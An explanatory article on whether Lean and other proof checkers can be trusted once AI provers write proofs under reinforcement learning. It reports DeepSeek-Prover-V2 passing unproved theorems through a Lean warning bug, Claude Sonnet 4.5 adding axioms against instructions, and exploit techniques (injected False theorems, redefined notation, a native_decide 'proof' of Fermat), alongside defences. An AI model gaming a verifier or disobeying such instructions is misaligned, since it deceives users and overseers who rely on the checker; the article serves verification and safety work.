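# Can a proof checker be trusted when a powerful AI writes the proofs?

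## How a proof checker works and what it is trusted to do

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light are among the best known. The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started one of the first, Automath, in 1968. For decades afterwards, users wrote their proofs largely by hand, which was slow. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimate in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a week of work. AI systems now write formal proofs too. Some are far longer than anyone will read, and most of the evidence that those proofs are correct is that the checker accepted them.

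Mathematicians had reasons to want such a verdict long before that. Barendregt and Wiedijk recall that Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture contained a mistake that nobody noticed for years, and that the classification of the finite simple groups took up about 10,000 pages and relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid. A mechanical checker replaces the referee's judgement of each step with a computation. But most programs of any size contain errors, so the checker's own correctness is then in doubt.

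### From source text to acceptance

One line of Lean is enough to show the whole process:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Eq.refl _
```

The claim is between the colon and `:=`, and the author's proof follows `:=`. `Eq.refl` is Lean's name for the principle that everything equals itself. The underscore is a blank for Lean to fill in.

Lean parses the line and passes it to the elaborator, the large, untrusted part of the system that turns what an author writes into fully explicit expressions. The line doesn't specify what kind of number 2 is, so the elaborator uses natural numbers and their addition, and writes the claim as something close to `@Eq Nat (2 + 2) 4`, an equality between two natural numbers. The formal statement is that expression together with every definition it uses, because the definitions give it its meaning. If the author had meant real numbers, the symbols on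 the screen would be the same, but the formal statement would be different, and according to course notes from Imperial College London, reflexivity alone would not prove it.

The elaborator then builds the proof. In *Eq.refl synthesised terms*, Pocock (2023) asked other Lean users how this kind of proof can work, since the finished proof of 2 + 3 = 5 never mentions 5. Kyle Miller answered by tracing the steps, which are the same for 2 + 2 = 4 except for the numerals. Reflexivity proves statements of the form x = x. To fit that form to the claim, the elaborator sets x to 2 + 2, then has to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same. It computes both sides, gets 4 each time, and fills the blank with `@Eq.refl Nat (2 + 2)`. This is the proof term, the fully explicit object that the kernel examines.

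The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. It receives the formal statement and the proof term, and it takes nothing from the elaborator's arithmetic on trust. It works out afresh what the term proves, which is 2 + 2 = 2 + 2, and compares this with the formal statement, 2 + 2 = 4. The two match only if 2 + 2 and 4 agree by definition. In Lean a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and addition obeys two defining equations, m + 0 = m and m + succ n = succ (m + n). Unfolding them gives

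```text
2 + 2  =  succ (2 + 1)  =  succ (succ (2 + 0))  =  succ (succ 2)  =  4
```

and the kernel accepts. (As Miller points out, the kernel of Lean 4 in fact has built-in arithmetic for numerals and skips the unfolding.) With 5 in place of 4 the comparison would have come down to 4 against 5, and the kernel would have rejected the same term.

Computation alone can prove only some equations. Rothgang (2024), in *Why is `2+2=4 := rfl`?*, gives the standard example: n + 0 = n holds by definition for every n, but 0 + n = n does not, because addition is defined by recursion on the second number. A proof of 0 + n = n needs induction, and its proof term contains a proof of the starting case and a proof of the step from each number to the next. The kernel checks that each part has the form that the induction rule requires.

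The example also uses no axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard ones. The first makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, the second makes related objects equal in a quotient, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice. Authors can add more, and Lean does not check whether a new axiom is true. But Lean tracks which axioms each theorem depends on, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter explains, so a reader can request the list. The list also shows when a proof is unfinished, because authors write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and `sorry` relies on an axiom that can prove anything.

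### Finding a proof and checking it

In that example the elaborator filled in one blank, but in serious work software fills in nearly everything. Authors mostly write tactics, which are short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". Each tactic runs a metaprogram, code that executes while Lean processes the file and can build declarations directly. Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* proves 2 + 2 = 4 with the tactic `decide`, which produces a different proof term from the one above. To check this term, the kernel has to run a decision procedure and confirm that it returns "true". Its task is still to check whether the term proves the statement.

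Checking whether a term proves a statement is much easier than finding the term. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that although no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists, an algorithm can determine whether a given object is a proof of a given statement, since the rules are few and each step either follows one of them or does not. The search can therefore be arbitrarily opaque and unreliable. Whether a proof term comes from a buggy tactic or a language model's guess, the kernel checks it and rejects it if it is wrong.

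Lean's kernel is an algorithm only in a loose sense, because a determined person can write input on which it never finishes. Lean's logic is so rich that whether two expressions are equal by definition is undecidable in general. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers know of the kernel failing to finish only on code written to provoke this. A check that never finishes accepts nothing, so the problem is inconvenient but doesn't let a false proof through.

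A proof checker helps only if the software runs it on the finished proof. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching program, Lambda Lab, that accepted a proof whenever its tactic layer reported success. A 2026 audit found four defects that together let the program announce that it had proved Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic, when it had not. In its sister program, Peano Lab, a 234-line checker now checks the finished proof term against the original goal, which the program stores where the tactics cannot alter it.

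That repair follows the de Bruijn criterion, which says that proofs should be checkable by a small independent program. Barendregt and Wiedijk argue that although a formal proof may take up megabytes, the program that checks it can be short enough for a mathematician or logician to inspect in the usual way, and anyone who distrusts that program can run another. Lean's kernel has an independent second implementation called Nanoda, written in Rust, which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, put at under 5,000 lines in March 2026. HOL Light has a simpler logic and an even smaller kernel. pqnelson, in *HOL Light*, counted 396 lines in a version from 2016, excluding blanks and comments. A specialist can read all of either program, but nobody can read all of the elaborator or a large AI-written proof.

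### Two designs for a kernel

Lean and Rocq meet the criterion by keeping proof terms. HOL Light belongs to an older family of proof assistants that dropped them to save memory. Robin Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored its proofs in full, and in 1972 it ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte of memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes how Milner got around this limit in the successor system, Edinburgh LCF, which carries out every step of a proof but keeps only the theorem.

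In an LCF-style system, the programming language prevents users from creating a theorem without proving it. Theorems are values of a special type, and only a few trusted functions can create values of that type. Harrison's *HOL Light* lists ten such functions, one for each primitive rule of inference. The system also has two principles of definition and three axioms. One of the ten functions takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. Users can write any programs they like on top of these functions. Harrison's own procedure for real arithmetic runs to several dozen pages of code. A bug in it would usually cause an error message. At worst, the procedure would return a different theorem from the one requested, but that theorem would still be valid because only the ten rules could have produced it.

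The designs require different kinds of trust. A sceptic who doubts a Lean proof can obtain an export file and check it on another machine with another checker. The file is plain data, containing definitions and proof terms, so a checker can read it without running the author's code. An LCF-style system in its basic form produces no such file, and Paulson says that the sceptic has to trust the kernel. The sceptic also has to trust the programming language's type checker, which prevents code outside the kernel from creating theorems. The lack of an export file may matter little when the sceptic knows the author and can question them. It matters more when the author is untrusted, because the sceptic then has to run the author's program again to recheck the proof.

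Lean has this advantage only once somebody exports the proof. ammkrn notes in *Type Checking in Lean 4* that people who rely on a proof they have not exported are also trusting the elaborator, the parser and other parts outside the kernel. Naskrecki says that neither design is automatically sound. A mistake in one of HOL Light's ten functions would be as bad as a mistake in Lean's kernel.

### What one proof of False would do

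How bad that is follows from a rule that practically every logic in use contains. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which stands for contradiction and which no rule proves outright. There is, however, a rule for using a proof of it:

```lean
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := False.elim h
```

Given `h`, a proof of `False`, the rule `False.elim` returns a proof of any statement the author chooses. The line that proves 2 + 2 = 5 would still pass if the statement were the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation. The step is even more direct in HOL Light, because Harrison's system defines falsity as "every proposition p holds", so anyone who has proved falsity can substitute any statement for p.

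The theorem above is harmless because it only describes what would follow from `h`. But if a checker accepts a proof of `False` without such an assumption, its acceptance of any other statement is no longer evidence that the statement is true. Accepting a different falsehood can also lead to `False`. For example, Lean can refute 2 + 2 = 5, so if a kernel error let through a proof of that equation, the proof and the refutation together would yield `False`. Accepting any falsehood that the system can refute is therefore as serious as accepting a contradiction, which is why people who look for kernel errors usually present what they find as a proof of `False`.

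### Soundness, consistency and truth

If a checker accepts a proof of `False`, the cause may be a bug in the checker or an inconsistency in its logic. A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs that are valid under the rules of its logic, and an error that lets it accept an invalid proof is called a soundness bug. A logic is consistent if its rules and axioms permit no proof of `False`. A claim is true if things are as it states.

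A proof checker can be sound even if the logic it checks is inconsistent. If an author adds an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 and derives `False` from it, the axiom makes the logic inconsistent, but the kernel is right to accept the derivation because it follows the rules. A checker for a consistent logic can also be unsound, for example when a bug in the kernel's code allows a step that the rules forbid.

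Even a consistent system can prove false statements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. One can therefore add the axiom "this arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction, and the enlarged system then proves something false. The theorem also applies to Lean's logic, so nobody can settle its consistency from within. Logicians can prove that the logic is consistent only by assuming that another theory, in practice a form of set theory, is consistent. Most mathematicians readily accept that assumption.

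If a sound checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms under the rules. To conclude that the original claim is true, we also need to know that the axioms are true and that the formal statement expresses the claim.

### The layers of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for acceptance to imply validity, including the software and hardware below the kernel. Mario Carneiro, a logician who has studied Lean's type theory, itemised it for Lean in a list that ammkrn reproduces, and Lean's developers keep a list of remaining assumptions in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter. Put together, and with the reader's own understanding of the statement at the top, the layers run as follows:

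1. The formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim.
2. The parser and elaborator turn the source text of the statement into the formal statement that its reader has in mind, and the display shows it faithfully.
3. The proof uses only axioms that the reader accepts.
4. The logic is consistent with those axioms.
5. The kernel implements the logic correctly, including shortcuts such as the built-in arithmetic.
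6. The surrounding tools load the right proof, compare the right statement and report the result honestly, and any sandbox around the author's code holds.
7. The compiler or interpreter for the kernel's own programming language works correctly.
8. So do the operating system, the firmware and the hardware.

Nobody needs to trust the elaborator with proofs, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. It still ranks near the top because it may turn the *statement* into something its reader did not expect, and the kernel would then check a proof of the wrong statement without detecting the error. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates the question of whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system from the question of whether it proves the theorem claimed. Independent checking helps with the first question.

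Tactics, search programs and AI systems are not part of the trusted base, with one exception. Lean allows a proof to depend on the result of running compiled code, which adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base. This dependence appears in the theorem's axiom list.

Trust in a proof checker is ultimately empirical. Pollack observes that machine-checked mathematics depends on knowledge of the physical world in a way that informal mathematics does not. In 1994, for example, Pentium processors were found to divide certain numbers incorrectly. Still, a random fault is far more likely to crash a checker or make it reject a valid proof than to make it accept an invalid one, and authors who want their proofs to be right seldom stumble on the odd input that a kernel mishandles. Much of people's confidence in proof assistants comes from use by such authors.

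In 2022, Paulson imagined a dishonest contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. He thought that designing a proof assistant to resist such a threat smacked of paranoia. Lean's developers now distinguish between honest and malicious proofs, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. How well does each of these layers hold up when an author is searching for an input that makes it fail?

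## What changes when proofs are selected by a powerful optimiser

A person who writes a formal proof usually writes one, tries to get it right, and repairs it if the checker rejects it. AI systems write thousands of proofs, and software discards those the checker rejects. The checker accepted the remaining proofs, which is all they are sure to have in common. Most were accepted because they are valid, but a proof can also be accepted, and so kept, because of a flaw in the checking.

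### Training on the checker's verdict

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model that the company DeepSeek released in April 2025 to write Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. They began with expert iteration, in which the current best model attempts the problems that earlier versions failed to solve, Lean checks the attempts, and those that pass become training examples for the next version. Reinforcement learning followed. Each round sampled 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, 8,192 in all. A candidate earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, and training made the better-scoring candidates for each problem more likely. In the early steps the model also lost reward when a proof departed from its planned outline, but Lean's check was the only measure of correctness in the reward.

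Suppose the model cannot prove one of the 256 theorems, and 31 of its 32 candidate proofs fail, but the other passes because of a flaw in the checking. That candidate gets the only reward in its group, so training makes proofs like it more common. This is usually called reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

After training, the checker's verdict is used to filter the model's attempts. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems stated in Lean, a model counts as solving a problem if any of its attempts passes. The largest version of DeepSeek's model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. Some provers use more of Lean's output than the verdict. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, describes a model that learns to correct its own proofs from Lean's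 error messages.

### How much an acceptance is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search begins, that the formal statement has a proof. Let q be the chance that the search finds a genuine proof if one exists, and b the chance that it finds an invalid proof that the checker accepts. When q and b are small, the search ends in an acceptance with probability of about pq + b, so

```text
P(genuine | accepted)  ≈  pq / (pq + b)
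```

The approximation ignores the rare search that would find both. "Genuine" means a valid proof of the formal statement as written, whether or not that statement expresses the intended claim. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements, with p fixed at 0.5 and b at 0.0001.

| Chance q of finding a genuine proof | Probability that an accepted proof is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
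| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 33% |
| 0.00001 | 5% |

The checker is equally good in every row, and only the difficulty of the problem changes. If a statement has no proof, pq is zero and every acceptance is an error, however small b is. So the risky statements are those that are very hard to prove and those that are false, including those that became false because somebody formalised them badly. Routine problems are much safer. As of 29 October 2026, four models tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified proofs, so q is close to 1 on problems of that kind. But people most want machines to settle famous open problems, where q may be tiny and nobody knows p.

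A longer search gives invalid proofs more chances to be accepted. Let f be the chance that a single attempt gets through because of a flaw. After n independent attempts, the chance b that at least one has got through this way is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is one in a million, b is about 0.8% after 8,192 attempts and about 63% after a million. A longer search also raises q, the chance of finding a genuine proof, so for a provable statement the balance between genuine and invalid proofs need not change. For an unprovable statement, only b grows. With unlimited search, the prover would eventually get every statement accepted, and we would learn nothing from an acceptance. Real attempts are not independent, and training can raise f once an exploit has earned a reward.

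All this assumes that f is above zero. If the prover can't produce anything that triggers a flaw, searching for longer does no harm. Our uncertainty about b is therefore mostly about whether such a flaw exists.

### A flaw that a prover used

DeepSeek's model found a bug in Lean. Ren and colleagues reported that the 671-billion-parameter version had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and that a version with only 7 billion parameters had solved 13 that the large one had not. The small model kept using an unusual technique for finite cardinalities, which the paper presented as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and illustrated with two examples. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, drew the Lean community's attention to the release, and less than a day later another user pointed out that the two examples didn't seem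 to prove anything.

Both proofs used a Lean command that searches the library for a suitable result. When the search fails, the command leaves a `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean is supposed to warn about it. In Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, a bug in the front end could suppress the warning. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that Lean then did not report the gap, add the theorem to its record of accepted results or send the proof to the kernel. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that its test software relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 should use the same mechanism. Because Lean gave no warning, the software counted the proof as correct.

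This was not a soundness bug, because the proofs never reached the kernel. The missing check was whether the theorem existed once Lean had finished. Rute considered which tools would have caught the problem. Neither building the whole project nor running lean4checker would have revealed it, because lean4checker reruns the kernel on the results that Lean has recorded, and the false theorem was not among them. Requesting the theorem's axioms would have revealed it incidentally, because Lean would have reported that the theorem was unknown. A tool that looks for each required theorem in the submission would also have caught it.

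The bug had little effect on DeepSeek's published scores. Users in Jiang's thread rechecked DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F proofs and found one that relied on the bug. In June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported that all 49 headline proofs had passed a stricter tool called SafeVerify. He lowered the score to 47 because two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems. According to users who read the revised paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek also described a problem from another benchmark, CombiBench, with contradictory assumptions that allowed the model to prove it without doing the intended mathematics.

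A benchmark score can therefore include invalid proofs, valid proofs of the wrong statement and valid proofs from contradictory assumptions. *ProofGate*, an audit of published Lean proofs, argues that reported scores don't distinguish between these problems, and tests for each one separately. Only the invalid proofs count towards b.

The known invalid proofs turned up roughly where the formula predicts. None of the 49 headline proofs was invalid, while the 13 extra problems were ones the large model had failed to solve, so genuine proofs of them were presumably scarce. The small model's results also look odd in hindsight. When it wrote proofs without explicit reasoning, its PutnamBench total rose from 11 to 15 to 23 as attempts per problem rose from 32 to 128 to 1,024. The large model reached only 16 in the same mode. With reasoning, the small model's total rose only from 9 to 11. The bug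 accounts for some of that difference, but it isn't clear from the public record how much.

### Honest error, selected error and deception

People disagreed about whether the model had cheated. Jason Rute at first described the case as an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that the main fault was in DeepSeek's software, which had never checked that the kernel accepted the proof. Thomas Zhu at first thought the model had hit the bug by coincidence, but he changed his mind after finding that the small model's unusual technique helped trigger it.

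A wrong proof can arise from honest error, selection or deliberate deception. An honest error comes from an author who is trying to be right, and it gets past a checker only if it happens to hit a flaw in the checker. A selected error survives because a process generates many proofs and keeps those that pass. In deliberate deception, the author knows the proof is wrong and intends somebody to believe it.

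Selection is enough to explain what DeepSeek's model did. The reward was the same for a valid proof and for an incomplete one that Lean failed to flag, so training did not favour the valid one. There is no evidence of intent. The small model wrote its two published examples in the mode without explicit reasoning, and Rute noted that nobody in the discussion had seen reasoning for the miniF2F proof either. He added that if they had, the false step might have looked legitimate. The flaw was also older than the behaviour. Version 1.5 used the same testing environment, but Xin had not seen the command in any of its proofs.

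Training selects proofs only for passing whatever it measures, and DeepSeek's training did not measure whether a proof would convince a reader. The false proofs were easy to spot once somebody looked. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline*, gave the false miniF2F proof to two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without access to Lean. Both identified the faulty line, but both also rejected a second proof that was valid, so a lab that relied on their judgement would have discarded a valid proof. If a lab added such a reviewer to the reward, training would start to select for proofs that pass the reviewer too.

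### Traps and word filters

GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, argued that a lab which rewards a prover based on the checker's verdict gives the prover an incentive to break the checker, and that nothing alerts the lab if the prover succeeds. One remedy would be to mix statements known to be false into the training problems, because an accepted proof of any of them would reveal a flaw.

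In the formula, a canary has p = 0, so the rate at which the checker accepts canaries directly estimates b. To be 95% confident that b is below 0.0001, a lab would need to run about 30,000 canaries without a single acceptance, searching as extensively for a proof of each as it does for a real problem. GasStationManager also worried that if a lab discards every model that a canary catches, the remaining models may have learned to avoid canaries. Rute raised the concern that a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false, so the canaries would have to be plausible.

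Rute also doubted that checkers must always have exploitable bugs. He argued that an exploit would have to be ingenious if acceptance depends on only a small amount of heavily inspected code. GasStationManager replied that some users will want to trust more than that small core. Eleven of the published miniF2F proofs from Kimina-Prover, another AI prover, depended on running compiled code, and therefore on Lean's compiler. The one GasStationManager looked at most closely used compiled code harmlessly, to count the elements of a small set.

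A simpler defence is to search the proof's text for forbidden words. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) described a test of this kind on 297 formal statements labelled as unsolved conjectures. It banned 19 words, treated warnings as errors and checked the axioms. One proof passed, in which Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast Google model, had apparently settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green in 178 seconds. Another user soon explained that the statement was a trivial bound already in the literature, which somebody had wrongly labelled as open research. The proof may well have been valid, but the case still illustrates that an apparent success probably has another explanation when real success is very unlikely. Others pointed out that the filter would miss known ways of making a file appear to prove a theorem. A list of banned words covers only the tricks its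 author has thought of, and a prover trained against it can earn rewards by using any others.

### Are proof assistants robust against adversaries?

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, which was on the forum LessWrong by mid-January 2026, warns against treating formal verification as a cure for unreliable AI. One worry is that an AI may add axioms that defeat the user's purpose. For instance, a proof that relies on the axiom of choice may be useless to someone who wanted to extract an algorithm from it. Another worry is that some proof assistants contain deliberate backdoors. In ACL2, an author can mark code as trusted and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3, and Lean's metaprogramming creates similar openings. The post answers the objection that a careful colleague would notice such code by asking readers to imagine an AI prone to reward hacking as the sender. It also points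 to bugs in the checkers themselves, such as the 9 open and 74 closed reports that the proof assistant Agda had under its label for proofs of `False`.

The axiom example is the weakest of these, because Lean lists every axiom that a theorem uses and most mathematicians accept choice. The user in the example has a valid proof, but not the kind they needed. The backdoors and bugs do concern false results, but a count of bug reports doesn't show how many of those bugs a proof-writing model could find and use. The post also acknowledges that its authors knew of no case in which an obscure proof of `False` had encouraged false confidence in an AI or a user.

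One commenter accepted most of the description but was more hopeful. The commenter argued that proof assistants are much closer to being robust than other systems one might train an AI against, and that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort rather than fundamental difficulty. They wrote the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and read AI-written code for attempts to change how Lean interprets a file, but had not yet seen any. The commenter knew of no holes in Lean's kernel, but people and AI systems found several in 2026.

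The point about effort has held up better. As late as December 2025, Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations. By February 2026, Lean users were recommending Comparator to people who tested AI-written proofs. Comparator is the Lean developers' tool for checking an untrusted solution against a trusted statement. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalization now requires every solution to pass it.

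*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, posted on LessWrong later in 2026, describes a $256 bet over what remains of the disagreement. It is signed by Max and Thomas, who both expect AI systems to keep finding and exploiting bugs in Lean. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-written proof that passes Comparator and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. He makes the argument about selection, that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that companies have strong financial reasons to use Lean for that training. He adds that a model trained to get past both the kernel and a lab's monitoring systems could probably fool many people as well.

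Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, bets that the experts will be quicker. A proof that passes Comparator has to exist as an export file, so investigators can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running the author's code. An exploit that gets past the kernel often causes problems elsewhere. For example, the malformed definition behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean. Thomas thinks people can audit a short proof well, but he is less confident about long ones. He calls an exploit buried in a very large proof "a completely different story", and language models can already produce 100 million lines of code.

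## Misleading proof files and how isolated re-checking stops them

Max and Thomas's bet is about proofs that pass Comparator, but much cruder files can deceive a person who opens them in an editor, even without a kernel bug. When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue check marks beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference, the marks mean that Lean has elaborated the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A dishonest author can choose those definitions, theorems and axioms, and can also run code inside the checking program.

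### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

Suppose a file contains two theorems:

```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem main_result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

Lean warns about `helper` because its author wrote `sorry` instead of a proof. But `main_result` has a complete proof that cites `helper`, so it gets blue check marks. A reader who looks only at `main_result` will believe that Lean has proved 2 + 2 = 5, when Lean has proved only that `main_result` follows from `helper`. The `sorry` is just one line away here, but in a large project it may be in an imported file that the reader never opens.

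If the author declares `helper` as an axiom instead, Lean gives no warning. According to the Lean Language Reference, an author can use an axiom to explore an idea before proving it, and a theorem that depends on an axiom may still be useful. But readers are misled if they assume the theorem is unconditional. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added axioms to its proofs despite instructions not to.

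### A different meaning for the same text

Lean lets authors introduce notation and decide what a symbol such as + means for a given kind of object. An author can therefore give + another meaning in the file that contains the theorem. A reader then believes the theorem is about addition, but the kernel has checked a proof about some other operation. The file still compiles, and its axiom list is clean. Rerunning the kernel doesn't help, because according to the Lean Language Reference, that check is meaningful only if nobody has used Lean's extensibility to change how Lean interprets the statement.

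Definitions allow the same deception. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but it becomes trivial if an earlier line of the file defines "prime" to include every positive whole number. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because the proof does establish the formal statement. Catching the deception requires comparing the formal statement, including every definition it uses, with the statement the reader wanted, because the text of the two theorems may be identical even when the definitions differ.

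### Code that runs while Lean reads the file

Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of the definitions and theorems it has accepted, and it doesn't recheck an entry when a later proof cites it. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg warned other users that a metaprogram can write a theorem straight into this record without sending it to the kernel. His example added a proof of `False`, which later theorems could use. Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, was surprised that it worked. A reader believes the kernel has checked a proof that it never received. The falsehood doesn't appear in the axiom list, because the metaprogram records it as a theorem.

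Metaprograms can also act outside Lean. They run with the permissions of whoever compiles the file, so they can change other files on the computer, which might include the checking tool or the statement that someone later plans to compare the theorem with. Lean's developers warn in the Lean Language Reference that once a malicious build has compromised a system, no further check on that system is meaningful.

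### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The kernel computes slowly, so for heavy computations Lean has a tactic called `native_decide`, which compiles a decision procedure to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. Proofs that use it rely on Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs call.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a proof of the theorem short enough for a screenshot, with blue check marks. Anthropic had needed 13 million lines of Lean to formalize the same theorem. The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level library function that cuts a piece out of a string. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned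 the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and by `native_decide` that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits says this was not a kernel soundness bug. The kernel accepted the compiled answer because `native_decide` had declared it as an axiom, and the rest of the proof followed correctly from that axiom. The theorem's axiom list contains the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. A reader who relies on the check marks will believe that Lean has proved the theorem, when Lean has established only that the theorem follows from the compiled code's output.

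All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Trail of Bits found it while testing a way of reviewing code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. About 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, a Lean contributor proposed a repair for a related memory error, which went into Lean's code about three hours after the report. A second contributor fixed the mismatch itself five days after the report. The Lean Language Reference's release notes of 14 September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), list both repairs.

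Users had already found similar faults. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, showed that compiled code could evaluate the largest 64-bit number as 1, which again led to a proof of `False`. Two months later, cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, reported a mismatch in a function that combines the elements of an array one by one. Given a stopping point beyond the end of the array, the function's definition stopped at the end, but the compiled version returned its starting value without combining anything. The compiler had correctly translated a faulty, faster implementation that the library's developers had attached to the function.

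Lean lets any author attach such a replacement and doesn't check that it computes the same function as the definition. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, therefore argued that a proof by `native_decide` relies on the compiler and an unbounded set of extensions to it. He thought the entry in the axiom list was useful for little except confirming, by its absence, that a proof doesn't use compiled computation. But Lean's developers consider tactics that use compiled computation in a limited way generally trustworthy when their authors are honest, because the code to trust is larger than the kernel but fixed and vetted.

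Lean has since made the assumption easier to see. In older versions, a single general axiom covered every compiled computation, and the kernel called the compiled code while it checked the proof. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that the tactic would instead run the computation and add a separate axiom for each result. The change arrived in Lean 4.29.0. A reader can now see which results a proof takes from compiled code and jump to the line that introduced each one, but the results are no more certain than before.

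### Four checks short of full isolation

Lean's developers describe a series of checks in order of strength, from the blue check marks up to Comparator. SafeVerify, GasStationManager's tool, belongs just below Comparator. The table gives the weakest check that stops each kind of misleading file.

| Problem with the file | Weakest check that stops it |
|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | Compiling without errors or warnings |
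| `sorry` in an earlier result | Listing the axioms |
| An added axiom | Listing the axioms |
| A proof by compiled computation | Listing the axioms |
| A theorem that the kernel never checked | lean4checker |
| An altered definition or notation | SafeVerify |
| Code that changes other files on the computer | Comparator |

Compiling a file without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the check marks. It catches proofs that an honest author left unfinished or a buggy tactic got wrong, which is enough for everyday work.

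To list the axioms a theorem depends on, the user writes `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. For `main_result` above, the list contains `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The list is reliable if the author is honest, but a dishonest author's code has already run in the process that prints the list, so it may have changed what the command does.

lean4checker starts a new process. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the resulting definitions and proof terms in a file with the extension `.olean`. lean4checker reads the saved file and replays it, which means sending the declarations to the kernel again. Limperg's false theorem then fails, because it has no valid proof. Lean treats one kind of entry differently. The kernel itself generates some of the rules that belong to each new data type, so replay generates them afresh and checks that the saved versions are identical. By default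 lean4checker takes imported files on trust. An option makes it replay them as well, which can take much longer.

According to Lean's *Deprecated* notice for the original tool, every copy of Lean since version 4.28.0 includes it under the name leanchecker, but it is not an external verifier because it uses Lean's own kernel. It doesn't check that the theorem is the one the reader wanted, so a redefined + passes. It also reads `.olean` files without validating their format, which an attacker could exploit by constructing a malformed one. Lean's developers still recommend running it routinely to catch errors in how Lean keeps its records and to deter simple attacks.

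*SafeVerify* adds the missing comparison. The user supplies two compiled files, a target that contains the statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission. SafeVerify replays both files, then checks that each declaration in the target has a counterpart in the submission with the same name, kind and formal statement. It allows only the three standard axioms. Definitions must match as well, except where the target leaves them unfinished for the author to complete. A user might not expect this exception to also cover any finished definition in the target that calls an unfinished one, so the submission may change both.

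Patel gave benchmark problems to three AI coding agents, which produced 371 proofs that compiled without `sorry`. SafeVerify accepted 332 of them. Most of the other 39 used `native_decide`, which SafeVerify rejects because a compiled computation leaves no proof term for the kernel to check. Many of these uses were innocuous, such as computing the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92. One was not in the spirit of the exercise, because the agent answered a counting problem from the 1990 Putnam competition by having the computer search every case. Most of the answers in the 39 rejected proofs may well be right.

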